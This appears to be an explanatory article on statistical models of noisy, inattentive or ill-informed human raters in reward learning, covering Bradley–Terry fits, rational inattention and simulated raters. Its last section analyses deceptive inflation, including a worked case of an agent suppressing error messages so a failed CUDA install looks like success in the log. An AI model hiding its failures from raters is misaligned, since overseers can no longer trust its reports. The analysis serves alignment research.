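# Statistical models of limited and noisy human raters in reward learning

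## How human comparisons become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mostly large language models, on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. In its most common form, a person, called the rater, reads two outputs and says which is better. Each recorded choice is a label. From many labels, a developer estimates a reward, which is a number for how good an output is, and then trains the system to produce outputs that score highly. Because nobody observes the reward itself, the estimate depends on a statistical model of the rater, which is a numerical assumption about how often people pick the better output and what leads them to pick the worse one.

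Developers ask for comparisons because comparisons are easy to give. Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that people can tell which of two answers is better well before they could write the better one themselves. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that qualities such as tone or safety seldom have one correct answer that a person could write for a system to copy.

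A preference label records which answer a rater chose, but not why. In the running example, a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the longer answer. The label doesn't show whether the rater knew the right name, liked the note of caution, or just assumed the longer answer was more careful.

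### Fitting scores to choices

Raters often disagree about the same pair. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time in the project behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. So the usual approach is to predict the probability of a choice rather than the choice itself.

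The function that assigns the scores is the reward model. To build one, developers typically take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in a layer that returns a single number. The Bradley–Terry model then turns two scores into a probability. If the outputs score r1 and r2,

P(first chosen) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% probability of choosing the first output. That probability is 55% when r1 exceeds r2 by 0.2, 73% when the difference is 1, and 98% when it is 4. The difference r1 − r2 is the log odds of the choice, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of choosing the first output and the probability of choosing the second.

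The developer fits the model by finding the scores that make the observed labels most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Suppose 73 of 100 raters choose output A over output B. A score difference d gives those labels a probability proportional to σ(d)^73 × (1 − σ(d))^27. That expression peaks where σ(d) = 0.73, so the estimated difference is about 1. If the same share of raters choose B over C, the estimated scores of A and C differ by about 2, and the model predicts that 88% of raters would choose A over C, although no rater has compared them.

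This is how a reward model scores everything from a limited set of labels. It assumes that log odds add up, though, and raters' choices can violate that assumption.

A neural network is trained on the same principle, but the developer adjusts the network's parameters instead of a separate score for each output. Liu and colleagues point out that when the score is a weighted sum of features, fitting it reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the two outputs' features. The labels determine only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary.

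### Training on the scores

A policy is a language model regarded as a set of probabilities over possible outputs. The standard pipeline has three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They then collect labels on pairs of its outputs and fit the reward model. In the last phase they adjust the policy to maximize

average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model).

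The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new output probabilities have moved from the old ones, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards outputs that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. For this phase, many developers use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits the size of each update. Best-of-N sampling is a simpler alternative that leaves the policy unchanged. The system draws N outputs and returns the one with the highest score.

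Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the penalized objective has an exact solution. The best policy π multiplies the starting model's probability for each output y by e^(r(y)/τ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = τ log[π(y)/π_start(y)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

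Both outputs in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains is a Bradley–Terry formula with policy probabilities where the scores used to be:

P(first chosen) = σ(τ log[π(y1)/π_start(y1)] − τ log[π(y2)/π_start(y2)]).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) chooses the policy that makes the recorded labels most probable under this formula, without a reinforcement learning loop. It still assumes that σ links reward differences to raters' choices. If that assumption is wrong, the error affects DPO too, unless the developer corrects the loss function.

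In the exact solution, a modest preference can also have a large effect. With τ = 0.1, a reward difference of 1, which corresponds to a 73% majority, multiplies the odds of producing the better output over the worse one by e^10, or about 22,000.

### Where the rater enters

Call the true difference in value between two outputs the reward gap, Δ: the difference as the rater would judge it with full attention and full information. The gap goes in and a label comes out. The rater model gives the probability that links them. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log odds of choosing the first output as

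log odds = η + βΔ.

The precision β says how strongly the reward gap moves the choice. The default η is a push towards one option that has nothing to do with the gap, such as a liking for whichever answer comes first or runs longer. Many models add a flip rate ε, the probability that a label comes out reversed whatever the size of the gap. With all three,

P(first chosen) = (1 − ε) σ(η + βΔ) + ε (1 − σ(η + βΔ)).

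The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit amounts to setting β = 1, η = 0 and ε = 0. Symbols vary between papers. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, use β for the penalty strength, written τ here, which is unrelated to the rater.

When the reward gap is large, at Δ = 4, a rater with β = 1 and no other source of error picks the better output 98% of the time. A flip rate of 0.1 lowers that to 89%. If β falls to 0.05 instead, the log odds shrink to 0.2, and the rater picks the better output 55% of the time. If a default of −1 is then added to the log odds, perhaps because the worse output is longer, the rater picks the better output only 31% of the time.

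The 55% split could also come from a rater with β = 1 facing a gap of only 0.2. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the outputs are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. A standard reward model treats both as close pairs.

A rater can miss a difference because of limited attention or limited knowledge. A rater with limited attention could see the difference but spends too little effort to detect it reliably, like someone who skims the two answers about South Africa. A rater with limited knowledge lacks the information or expertise to see it, no matter how hard they try. An example is someone who doesn't know who the president is and can't look it up. Kaufmann and colleagues recount a purer case of limited knowledge, in which an agent learned behavior that looked right only from the one camera angle the raters had.

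### Origins of the formula

The mathematics is much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people perceive the value of each option with some random error and choose whichever seems higher at that moment. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 model of paired comparisons has the same interpretation but assumes a different error distribution. In 1959 Duncan Luce connected the rule to the axiom that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. Elo ratings in chess use a similar model, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win, much as a difference in scores predicts which output a rater will choose.

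*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the approach to deep neural networks. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of software agents playing Atari games or moving simulated robots, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. Between 30 minutes and five hours of this work was enough to train agents on most of the tasks, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

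Christiano and colleagues already departed from plain Bradley–Terry by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers uniformly at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is. Half of those random answers are correct by chance, so the assumption is equivalent to a 5% flip rate, and no choice probability can exceed 95%.

The 10% allowance matters most for mistakes on easy pairs. At a score difference of 8, plain Bradley–Terry gives a wrong label a probability of about 0.03%, so a single mistake by a contractor lowers the log likelihood by 8 and can pull the two scores together. With the allowance, the same mistake lowers it by about 3 and need not affect the fit much.

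### Three meanings of loss

Researchers measure the harm from a poor rater model in at least three ways. Reward error is the average squared difference between the estimated reward and the true one. Ranking error is the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the wrong order. Benchmarks usually report its complement, accuracy. Regret is the true value lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one.

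The three can disagree completely. Suppose a prompt has four possible outputs and the system returns whichever one scores highest. The table gives the true rewards and the scores from three imaginary reward models. Each set of values averages zero, so the arbitrary zero point doesn't affect the comparison.

| | True reward | Stretched | Scrambled | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 3 | 9 | 3 | 1.9 |
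| Output B | 1 | 3 | −3 | 2.1 |
| Output C | −1 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| Output D | −3 | −9 | 1 | −3 |
| Reward error | – | 20 | 8 | 0.6 |
| Pairs in wrong order | – | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Regret | – | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The near miss has by far the smallest reward error of the three models, but it is the only one that fails to pick the best option. It returns B, which is worth 1, instead of A, which is worth 3. The scrambled model ranks half the pairs wrongly but still returns A, because it only misorders the options below A.

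A Bradley–Terry fit would return the stretched model if every rater had a precision of 3 and the developer assumed 1. The stretched model's order is perfect, and Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to preserve order. That is true for best-of-N sampling but not quite true for penalized training, where tripling every score has the same effect as cutting τ to a third.

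Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that numerical rewards mean much when people supply only comparisons. They prefer to measure regret by win rate, the share of comparisons that a system's outputs win against a reference model's. By that measure, a well-tuned best-of-N system does well if the ranking error is small. They also show that a small ranking error does not guarantee small regret in true reward, because ranking error counts every reversed pair equally, whether the two outputs differ by a hundredth of a point or by ten points.

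A small average reward error over typical outputs doesn't guarantee a good policy. If an output appears once in 10,000 samples and the reward model overrates it by 10 points, it adds only 0.01 to the average squared error. A policy trained to maximize the reward may still learn to produce that output. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. In a post with the same title, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that learns to refuse dangerous requests in every ordinary style but complies with those in an odd format that the training data hardly cover. The paper's worst-case result proves that such a reward model can exist, but doesn't establish how often training produces one.

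In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data in which they had reversed different shares of the labels, then used each in turn as the true reward for evaluating the other nine. Accuracy predicted how well the resulting system performed, with a rank correlation of 0.75 under best-of-N sampling and 0.61 under PPO, but reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different regret. These correlations may not hold for human labels, because the reversals were random and real raters err more on some pairs than on others.

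Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model, one that puts every pair of outputs in the right order, can train a policy arbitrarily slowly. This happens when the outputs the policy is likely to produce have such similar scores that the training gradient is close to zero.

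## Choosing a model of limited attention

A developer who knows that raters skim still has to choose a model of how skimming affects their labels. Skimming might make raters a little unreliable on every pair, or it might cause errors mainly on pairs that take work to judge. Raters might also answer carefully most of the time and click at random for the rest. Each assumption gives a different formula for the probability of a correct label, and the formulas differ most when one output is much better than the other.

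Suppose raters compare two pairs of answers to the question about South Africa's president. In the close pair, both answers name the right person and one is slightly better worded, so the reward gap is Δ = 0.2. Raters read the wording attentively, with a precision of β = 1. In the hidden-difference pair, both answers read equally well but one names a president who has left office, and Δ = 2. Any rater could look the name up, but few do, so β = 0.1. The product βΔ is 0.2 for both pairs, so 55% of raters pick the better answer in each.

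However, mistakes on the hidden difference are more serious. A system that follows a single label loses 0.9 on average there, compared with 0.09 on the close pair.

### One precision for every choice

The simplest model uses the same β for all comparisons:

P(better output chosen) = σ(βΔ).

One way to derive this rule is from random utility, Thurstone's picture of a rater who perceives each value with some error. Suppose the outputs are worth r1 and r2, with Δ = r1 − r2, and the rater compares βr1 + e1 with βr2 + e2. The errors e1 and e2 are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−e^−x). Then:

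1. The rater picks output 1 whenever e2 is less than e1 + βΔ.
2. If e1 happens to equal x, the probability of that is exp(−e^−(x + βΔ)).
3. Averaging over all x, with the Gumbel density e^−x exp(−e^−x) as the weight, gives ∫ e^−x exp(−e^−x (1 + e^−βΔ)) dx.
4. Substituting t = e^−x turns this into ∫ exp(−t (1 + e^−βΔ)) dt from zero to infinity, which is 1/(1 + e^−βΔ), or σ(βΔ).

Dividing both sides of the comparison by the precision β shows that the rater sees each true value plus an error with a standard deviation of about 1.28/β. At β = 0.1, the typical error is about 13, much larger than a gap of 2 between true values.

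Modelers assume Gumbel errors, which give the logistic rule, mostly because the integral then has a closed form. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), point out that nobody has a clear economic or psychological reason for the choice. Normally distributed errors give Thurstone's model instead, and its predictions on close pairs are almost the same. With the two curves scaled to have the same slope at zero, both predict 73% accuracy at a gap of 1. The predictions differ much more on easy pairs. At a gap of 8, the logistic rule predicts a wrong label about once in 3,000 comparisons and the normal rule about once in four million, so a careless click distorts a fit based on normal errors even more.

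Kaufmann and colleagues report another derivation, which does without perceptual errors. It starts from a rater who settles for good enough, in the sense that the rater's choice is worth s less than the best option on average. Many sets of choice probabilities meet that standard. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most random of them, so that the modeler assumes nothing about the rater beyond the shortfall s. If option i has value r_i and probability p_i, the modeler maximizes

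−Σ p_i log p_i, subject to Σ p_i r_i = r_best − s and Σ p_i = 1.

Let β and m be the multipliers on the two constraints. Setting the derivative with respect to each p_i to zero gives −log p_i − 1 + βr_i + m = 0. So p_i is proportional to e^(βr_i), and with two options the log odds are βΔ. β is larger when the shortfall is smaller.

This argument is weaker for pairs than it looks. On a single pair the shortfall is (1 − p)Δ, where p is the probability of picking the better output, so fixing s determines p without any appeal to entropy. A rater who tolerates a shortfall of 0.09 on every pair has a precision β of 1 when the gap Δ is 0.2 and about 1.5 when the gap is 2. A single β for all pairs follows only if the rater's standard applies to the average shortfall over the batch, which lets the rater make more mistakes on pairs with small gaps.

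A single β also cannot describe both pairs of answers about South Africa. With β = 1, the model predicts that 88% of raters catch the outdated name. With β = 0.1, it predicts an almost even split (50.5%) on wording, even though raters read the wording carefully.

One value of β may not fit all raters, even on a uniform task. Xing analyzed 31,854 trials in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap was known on every trial. The fitted slope β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 per step of difference. At a gap of one step, those slopes correspond to 61% and 94% accuracy. Xing notes that β reflects effort and eyesight as well as attention, so the sixfold range doesn't show that some participants simply tried harder.

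### Attention as something the rater pays for

The economist Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention explains where β might come from. The rater starts with beliefs about the two outputs, decides what to learn about them and how much, and then chooses one. Because learning takes effort, the theory needs a measure of information, and it uses the average fall in entropy, or uncertainty, in the rater's beliefs. Matějka and McKay motivate this measure with a rater who asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each taking the same effort, because the expected number of questions is proportional to the fall in entropy.

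Let ω stand for the facts that matter to the comparison, such as who is president now. The rater believes that ω has probability μ(ω), and would get payoff u(a, ω) from choosing output a. The unit cost κ is the payoff that the rater gives up for each unit of information, in the definition of *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026). The rater picks the probabilities p(a | ω) of choosing each output in each state of the facts, to maximize

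expected payoff − κ × information,

where the information is Σ μ(ω) p(a | ω) log[p(a | ω)/p̄(a)], summed over a and ω, and p̄(a) is the overall probability of choosing a before the rater learns anything. Xing sets out the solution for two outputs:

1. Raising p(a | ω) slightly raises the expected payoff at the rate μ(ω) u(a, ω).
2. It raises the information at the rate μ(ω) log[p(a | ω)/p̄(a)]. Changing p(a | ω) also changes p̄(a), but the extra terms cancel.
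3. The probabilities of the two outputs must sum to one in every state, which adds a multiplier λ(ω). At the optimum, μ(ω) u(a, ω) − κ μ(ω) log[p(a | ω)/p̄(a)] + λ(ω) = 0.
4. Dividing by κμ(ω) and rearranging gives log p(a | ω) = log p̄(a) + u(a, ω)/κ + a term that is the same for both outputs.
5. Subtracting the equation for output 2 from the equation for output 1 removes that term and leaves

log odds = log[p̄(1)/p̄(2)] + Δ/κ.

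The precision is β = 1/κ, and the default is η = log[p̄(1)/p̄(2)]. If the outputs look alike before the rater reads them, η is zero and the rule reduces to σ(Δ/κ). *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (2026) applies the same kind of rule to people who use language models.

The hidden difference corresponds to κ = 10. Suppose the rater thinks the two answers are equally likely to contain the wrong name. Learning for certain which one does takes log 2 = 0.69 units of information and incurs a penalty of 6.9, but it raises the expected payoff by only 1, since a guess is right half the time. The optimal rater therefore looks only briefly and is right 55% of the time, which raises the expected payoff by 0.10 over guessing and incurs a penalty of 0.05.

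### Defaults grow as attention falls

In this theory, the default follows from what the rater expects and how hard it is to check. There is no general formula for p̄, but it must equal the average, over all states of the facts, of the choice probabilities computed from it. In simple cases, this condition determines p̄.

Suppose a rater correctly believes that the longer of two answers is better 60% of the time, and that the two always differ in value by 2. The table gives the rater's optimal behavior at four information costs.

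| Cost κ | Precision β | Default η towards the longer answer | Picks the longer answer | Correct when the longer is better | Correct when the shorter is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 63% | 93% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 72% | 87% | 52% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.29 | 91% | 94% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.1 | unbounded | 100% | 100% | 0% |

At a cost of 10, a mild and accurate hunch about length is enough for the rater not to read the answers at all. The rater then always picks the longer answer, so the labels look perfectly consistent. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) describes how, in general, some options can have an overall probability of zero of being chosen, so the chooser never considers them, however good they turn out to be.

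In the single-precision model, σ(βΔ), less attention pushes labels towards an even split, whereas under rational inattention it pushes them towards whatever the rater expected beforehand, which could be a 50–50 or 100–0 split.

Matějka and McKay also show that multiplying all payoffs by a constant has the same effect as dividing the information cost by it, so people pay more attention when more depends on the choice. But the payoff in the formula is the rater's own, so a contractor who earns the same fee for either label has little reason to look closely at a pair just because its reward gap is large. Xing avoids this problem by assuming that the rater's payoff encodes the criterion the developer intends. How well this assumption holds presumably depends on how a project pays and checks its raters.

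The theory also changes the predictions for raters who pick the best of several outputs. Under the ordinary logistic rule, adding a copy of an option lowers the probability of every other option. In the standard example, a traveler is indifferent between a train and a bus, and then a second bus arrives that differs only in color. The logistic rule gives each vehicle a probability of one third, but a rationally inattentive traveler who knows the buses are equivalent still takes the train half the time. A reward model fitted to best-of-four choices with the logistic rule could therefore misestimate the reward of an output that was compared with several near-copies of another. The problem doesn't arise when raters compare only two outputs at a time.

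### From the theory to observed labels

According to Xing, rational inattention theory motivates the formula log odds = η + βΔ for observed labels but does not imply it in general.

The derivation gives the probability of a choice for one state of the facts. A developer usually sees labels pooled over many states, and an average of logistic curves isn't a logistic curve. If half the comparisons in a pool have a gap of 0 and the other half have a gap of 4, raters with β = 1 are right 74% of the time, but the formula predicts 88% at the average gap of 2.

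The formula also fails at the opposite extreme, where the rater knows the gap in advance. The rater then has nothing to find out, and the optimal choice is always the better output. The formula holds exactly when the facts are fixed but the rater doesn't know them beforehand, the optimal strategy gives both outputs some chance of being chosen, and the labels all come from that one state of the facts.

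Xing therefore adopts the formula as an assumption, gives each comparison its own β and η, and lets η cover both prior beliefs and surface effects. This attention-scaled model can describe both the close pair and the hidden difference. The developer can use it without assuming that raters optimize anything. Drift-diffusion models, in which a rater accumulates evidence and then stops, lead to a similar rule, in which stopping early acts like a low β.

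### Flips and lapses

A flip rate describes a different kind of inattention, the accidental wrong click. With the default set to zero, the formula that combines β, η and ε simplifies to

P(better output chosen) = ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(βΔ).

Some researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, use a lapse rate instead of a flip rate. The lapse rate is the share of comparisons that the rater answers at random, and it is twice the equivalent flip rate. Kaufmann and colleagues compare the approach to Huber's contamination model in statistics, in which a fixed share of the data comes from an unrelated source.

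The next table shows the accuracy that each model predicts as the gap grows.

| Model | Δ = 0.2 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 4 | Δ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 55.0% | 73.1% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| β = 0.25 | 51.2% | 56.2% | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| β = 1, ε = 0.1 | 54.0% | 68.5% | 88.6% | 90.0% |

The error rate from low precision approaches zero as the gap Δ grows. Once βΔ is well above 1, the rate is roughly e^−βΔ, so it halves each time the gap grows by 0.69/β. Flips keep the error rate from falling below ε, however large the gap. With ε = 0.1, accuracy can't exceed 90% and the log odds of a correct choice can't exceed 2.2. The rater with β = 0.25 is less accurate than the flipping rater at gaps below about 9 and more accurate at larger ones.

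The two kinds of error are nearly impossible to tell apart on close pairs. Near Δ = 0, a flip rate of ε has the same effect as multiplying β by 1 − 2ε, so a rater with β = 1 and ε = 0.1 looks almost the same as one with β = 0.8 and no random flips. At a gap of 0.2, both are right 54.0% of the time. Developers need labels on pairs with large gaps to determine which model applies.

Flips could also explain the hidden difference. With β = 1 and a gap of 2, a flip rate of 0.43 brings accuracy down to 55%. That rate is implausibly high for accidental errors, and it would also have to apply to the close pair, cutting accuracy there to less than 51%. A constant flip rate is a suitable model of accidents but a poor one of raters who overlook one particular kind of fault.

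### The simulated raters of B-Pref

Researchers often test reward learning on simulated raters because they can't observe the true reward with real people. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that uses such raters to compare short clips of simulated robots. Each rater departs from perfect judgment in one way.

| Simulated rater | Rule | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Picks the clip with the higher total reward | β → ∞ |
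| Noisy | Follows σ(βΔ) | β = 1 |
| Mistaken | Judges perfectly, then flips some labels | ε = 0.1 |
| Short-sighted | Discounts reward by 10% for each step before the end of the clip | γ = 0.9 |
| Skipping | Gives no label if neither clip reaches a minimum reward | threshold above 0 |
| Equal | Marks the clips as equally good if the gap is small | threshold above 0 |

The short-sighted rater is the only one of these models whose errors aren't random. Suppose clip A earns 1 point ten steps before the end and clip B earns half a point on the final step. A is better, but the discount shrinks its point to 0.35, so the rater picks B every time, and repeating the question would never reveal the mistake. No flip rate below one half and no positive β can reproduce this consistent preference for B. The nearest equivalent for text might be a rater who mostly remembers the last paragraph of a long answer.

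Lee and colleagues trained two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms performed fairly well with the perfect, skipping and equal raters, whose labels are never wrong, and often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken ones. On the harder walking task, the skipping and equal raters' labels were more useful than the perfect rater's. So for these algorithms, raters who decline to choose seem to do much less harm than raters who guess.

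The results don't show whether noise or flips are worse, because the two raters make different numbers of mistakes. With a precision of 1, the noisy rater's error rate depends on the task. The rater is almost perfect if two clips typically differ by 10 points of reward, but close to random if they differ by 0.1. Anyone who reuses these raters should report how often the raters' labels are wrong. *RIME* (2024) reuses the mistaken and equal raters, and avoids a similar problem with the equal rater by tying its threshold to the task. It counts two clips as equal if their rewards differ by less than 10% of what the current policy earns on average over a clip of that length.

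### Are people Boltzmann choosers?

Researchers in reinforcement learning often call σ(βΔ) the Boltzmann model, after the distribution in physics with the same form. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object that it treats people as noisy but unbiased. They argue that feedback depends on who gives it and in what setting, and that it changes over time as people learn the task or get tired. They call B-Pref a promising step but criticize it because its raters are based on neither human data nor research on cognitive biases.

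The objection to the Boltzmann model is strongest where bias outweighs the reward gap Δ. When β and Δ are both positive, σ(βΔ) exceeds one half, so the model implies that a majority vote will pick the better answer given enough labels. But a rater who prefers confident prose to accurate prose can be wrong most of the time on certain pairs, and more labels from the same kind of rater only make the wrong answer look more certain. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), which proposes an alternative model for people who err systematically, argues that if the Boltzmann model can't explain what people do when the reward is known, it can't be used to infer an unknown reward from their behavior.

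*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports that a fitted rationality parameter β can approximate many biases. The study simulated people who were short-sighted, who fixated on the most intense moments, or who were too optimistic about what would happen. For the first two groups, estimating β from choices made under a known reward led to lower regret than assuming β = 1, but it brought no improvement for the optimists. A learner given the exact form of the bias often did far better than one that fitted β. These results come from demonstrations, in which the simulated person performs the task, so they apply to comparisons only by analogy.

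Both sides have a point, because a fitted β controls how much weight the learner gives the labels, while a model of the bias describes which way they mislead. Lowering β helps if the learner would otherwise give misleading labels full weight, but it provides no information about the direction of the bias, which η represents in the attention-scaled model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) takes an intermediate approach and adjusts β for each piece of feedback according to what the responses contain, so that a developer could give less weight to labels where a bias is likely and leave the rest unchanged.

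More realistic models have drawbacks, as Lindner and El-Assady acknowledge. Simple models are popular largely because they keep learning tractable. A model with a separate β and η for every comparison can fit any set of choice frequencies, so labels alone can't disprove it.

### What speaks for each model in practice

A single precision β is sensible when similar raters judge similar pairs and the developer mainly needs a ranking. Its exact value then hardly matters because, as with the stretched reward model, a wrong β preserves the ranking and only shifts the effective penalty strength τ, which developers tune anyway.

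A flip rate is easy to add and to check. The developer mixes in some pairs where one output is obviously worse, such as an answer to a different question, and counts the raters' mistakes. If raters get 12 of 200 such pairs wrong, a flip rate of about 6% is a reasonable estimate. Raters who pass this check may still miss hidden differences, because the developer chose test pairs whose differences were obvious.

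A separate precision for each comparison, or at least for each type of comparison, is worth estimating when a dataset mixes things that raters see at a glance with things they would have to look up. Tone and factual accuracy are a likely example. Besides the labels, the developer then needs some evidence about attention, such as how long raters took.

Rational inattention is harder to fit because the rater's prior beliefs are unknown, but it is useful for designing the labeling job. It suggests that paying for accuracy, or making facts easier to check, should both raise β and weaken defaults. It also gives a reason not to tell raters which answer is usually better. In the example with the longer answers, being 60% sure beforehand was enough to make checking not worthwhile at a cost of 10.

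The simulated raters, preferably combined, are the practical option for testing a learning algorithm before any people are involved. Real raters can be short-sighted, imprecise and careless at once, and a developer can simulate all three together because Lee and colleagues' code applies the discount, the precision and the flips in sequence.

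## Choosing a model of limited knowledge

A developer can pay raters to read more slowly, but slow reading doesn't tell anyone who the president of South Africa is. Suppose the two answers from the running example read equally well, and the one that names Cyril Ramaphosa is better by Δ = 2. A rater who puts probability q on Jacob Zuma still being president expects the Ramaphosa answer to be better by

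(1 − q) × 2 − q × 2 = 2(1 − 2q).

A rater with no idea has q = 0.5, expects no difference between the answers and has to guess. A rater who is 80% sure of Zuma expects a gap of −1.2 and, with a precision of β = 1, picks the better answer 23% of the time. Taking the majority vote of 11 such raters lowers this to about 2%. A single, more attentive rater with β = 3 is right only 3% of the time, because the rater applies the false belief more consistently.

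In general, if a rater misjudges the gap by m, the log odds of picking the better output are β(Δ + m). Here m is −3.2. The product βm acts as a default η, but unlike the defaults of rational inattention, it is proportional to β. The value of m depends on what the rater is missing, and researchers have built separate models for the main cases.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

AI agents now do much of their work out of sight. They search the web, run commands and edit files, and the rater sees a summary or a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater in this position. Let s be everything that happened and G(s) its return, meaning the total reward it earned. The rater sees only an observation o and holds a belief B(s | o), the probability that s happened given what is visible. The rater compares expected returns under that belief:

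P(first chosen) = σ(β[Σ B(s | o1) G(s) − Σ B(s | o2) G(s)]),

where each sum runs over all possible s. The belief can be any probability distribution, so the model covers gullible and paranoid raters as well as sensible ones.

A developer who ignores the missing information fits the ordinary model, in which the log odds are β[G(s1) − G(s2)]. If the same events always produce the same observation, unlimited labels then lead to the wrong return function:

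G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) G(s′), summed over s′.

The estimate G_obs(s) measures how good s looks to the rater, which can differ from its true value G(s). Reinforcement learning on this estimate maximizes J_obs(π), the average of G_obs over what the policy π does, when it should maximize J(π), the average of G. Direct preference optimization has the same problem.

The one exception is a rater who knows exactly which policy produced the behavior and reasons perfectly. This rater's errors average out, so J_obs equals J, and the rater could give correct feedback without looking at the log. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, which seems right because the policy changes throughout training.

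### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Write E⁺(π) for the average amount by which the rater overestimates what a policy does, counting underestimates as zero, and E⁻(π) for the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. Then

J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs, meaning that the rater overestimates it more and it looks better. It shows overjustification if it has a lower E⁻ and a lower J, meaning that the rater underestimates it less but its real value is lower. The paper's example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work. The advisor is better informed, but there is no time left to plan the next steps.

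Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only ways naive training can go wrong in this setting. Let π* be a truly optimal policy and π_obs the policy naive training selects, and suppose that π_obs is not truly optimal and that π* is not optimal under the objective naive training maximizes.

1. Then J_obs(π_obs) > J_obs(π*), while J(π_obs) < J(π*).
2. By the formula above, E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be larger for π_obs than for π*.
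3. So either E⁺ is larger or E⁻ is smaller, or both.
4. A larger E⁺, together with the higher J_obs, is deceptive inflation. A smaller E⁻, together with the lower J, is overjustification.

Neither definition mentions intent. A policy can meet the definition of deceptive inflation simply because training reinforced whatever looked good.

### An agent that can hide its errors

Lang and colleagues work through a simple case in which an agent installs software on a user's computer and the rater sees only the log. Installing the drivers for a graphics card earns 1 point. The agent can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the card. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5.

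The agent can also add "2>/dev/null" to the command, which discards error messages. If the CUDA installation then fails, the log shows the drivers and nothing about CUDA, just as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers. The rater takes off a further r points for hidden failures.

Let p_hide be the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure on seeing such a log. The log then looks worth

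(1 − p_hide) × 1 + p_hide × (1 − 5 − r) = 1 − p_hide(5 + r).

A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. A successful installation looks the same either way, so hiding errors looks better when 1 − p_hide(5 + r) > −4, or equivalently when p_hide < 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, the threshold is 0.83. The next table gives the average returns for r = 1.

| Chance of success | Behavior | True return | Apparent return, p_hide = 0.5 | Apparent return, p_hide = 0.9 |
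|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 50% | Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Try CUDA, log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Try CUDA, hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |
| 10% | Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |

When CUDA has a 50% chance of installing, the agent should try to install it and log any errors. A rater with p_hide = 0.5 instead trains the agent to hide the errors, which is deceptive inflation. A more suspicious rater, with p_hide = 0.9, trains the agent to log them.

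When the chance of success is only 10%, a suspicious rater no longer leads training to the right behavior. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, but the rater takes a log that ends there as a sign of hidden errors. Naive training therefore selects an attempt that will probably fail but leaves its errors visible, which is overjustification. No value of p_hide fixes this, because an attempt with hidden errors always looks better than stopping. It leaves the same log as stopping if it fails and a much better one if it succeeds.

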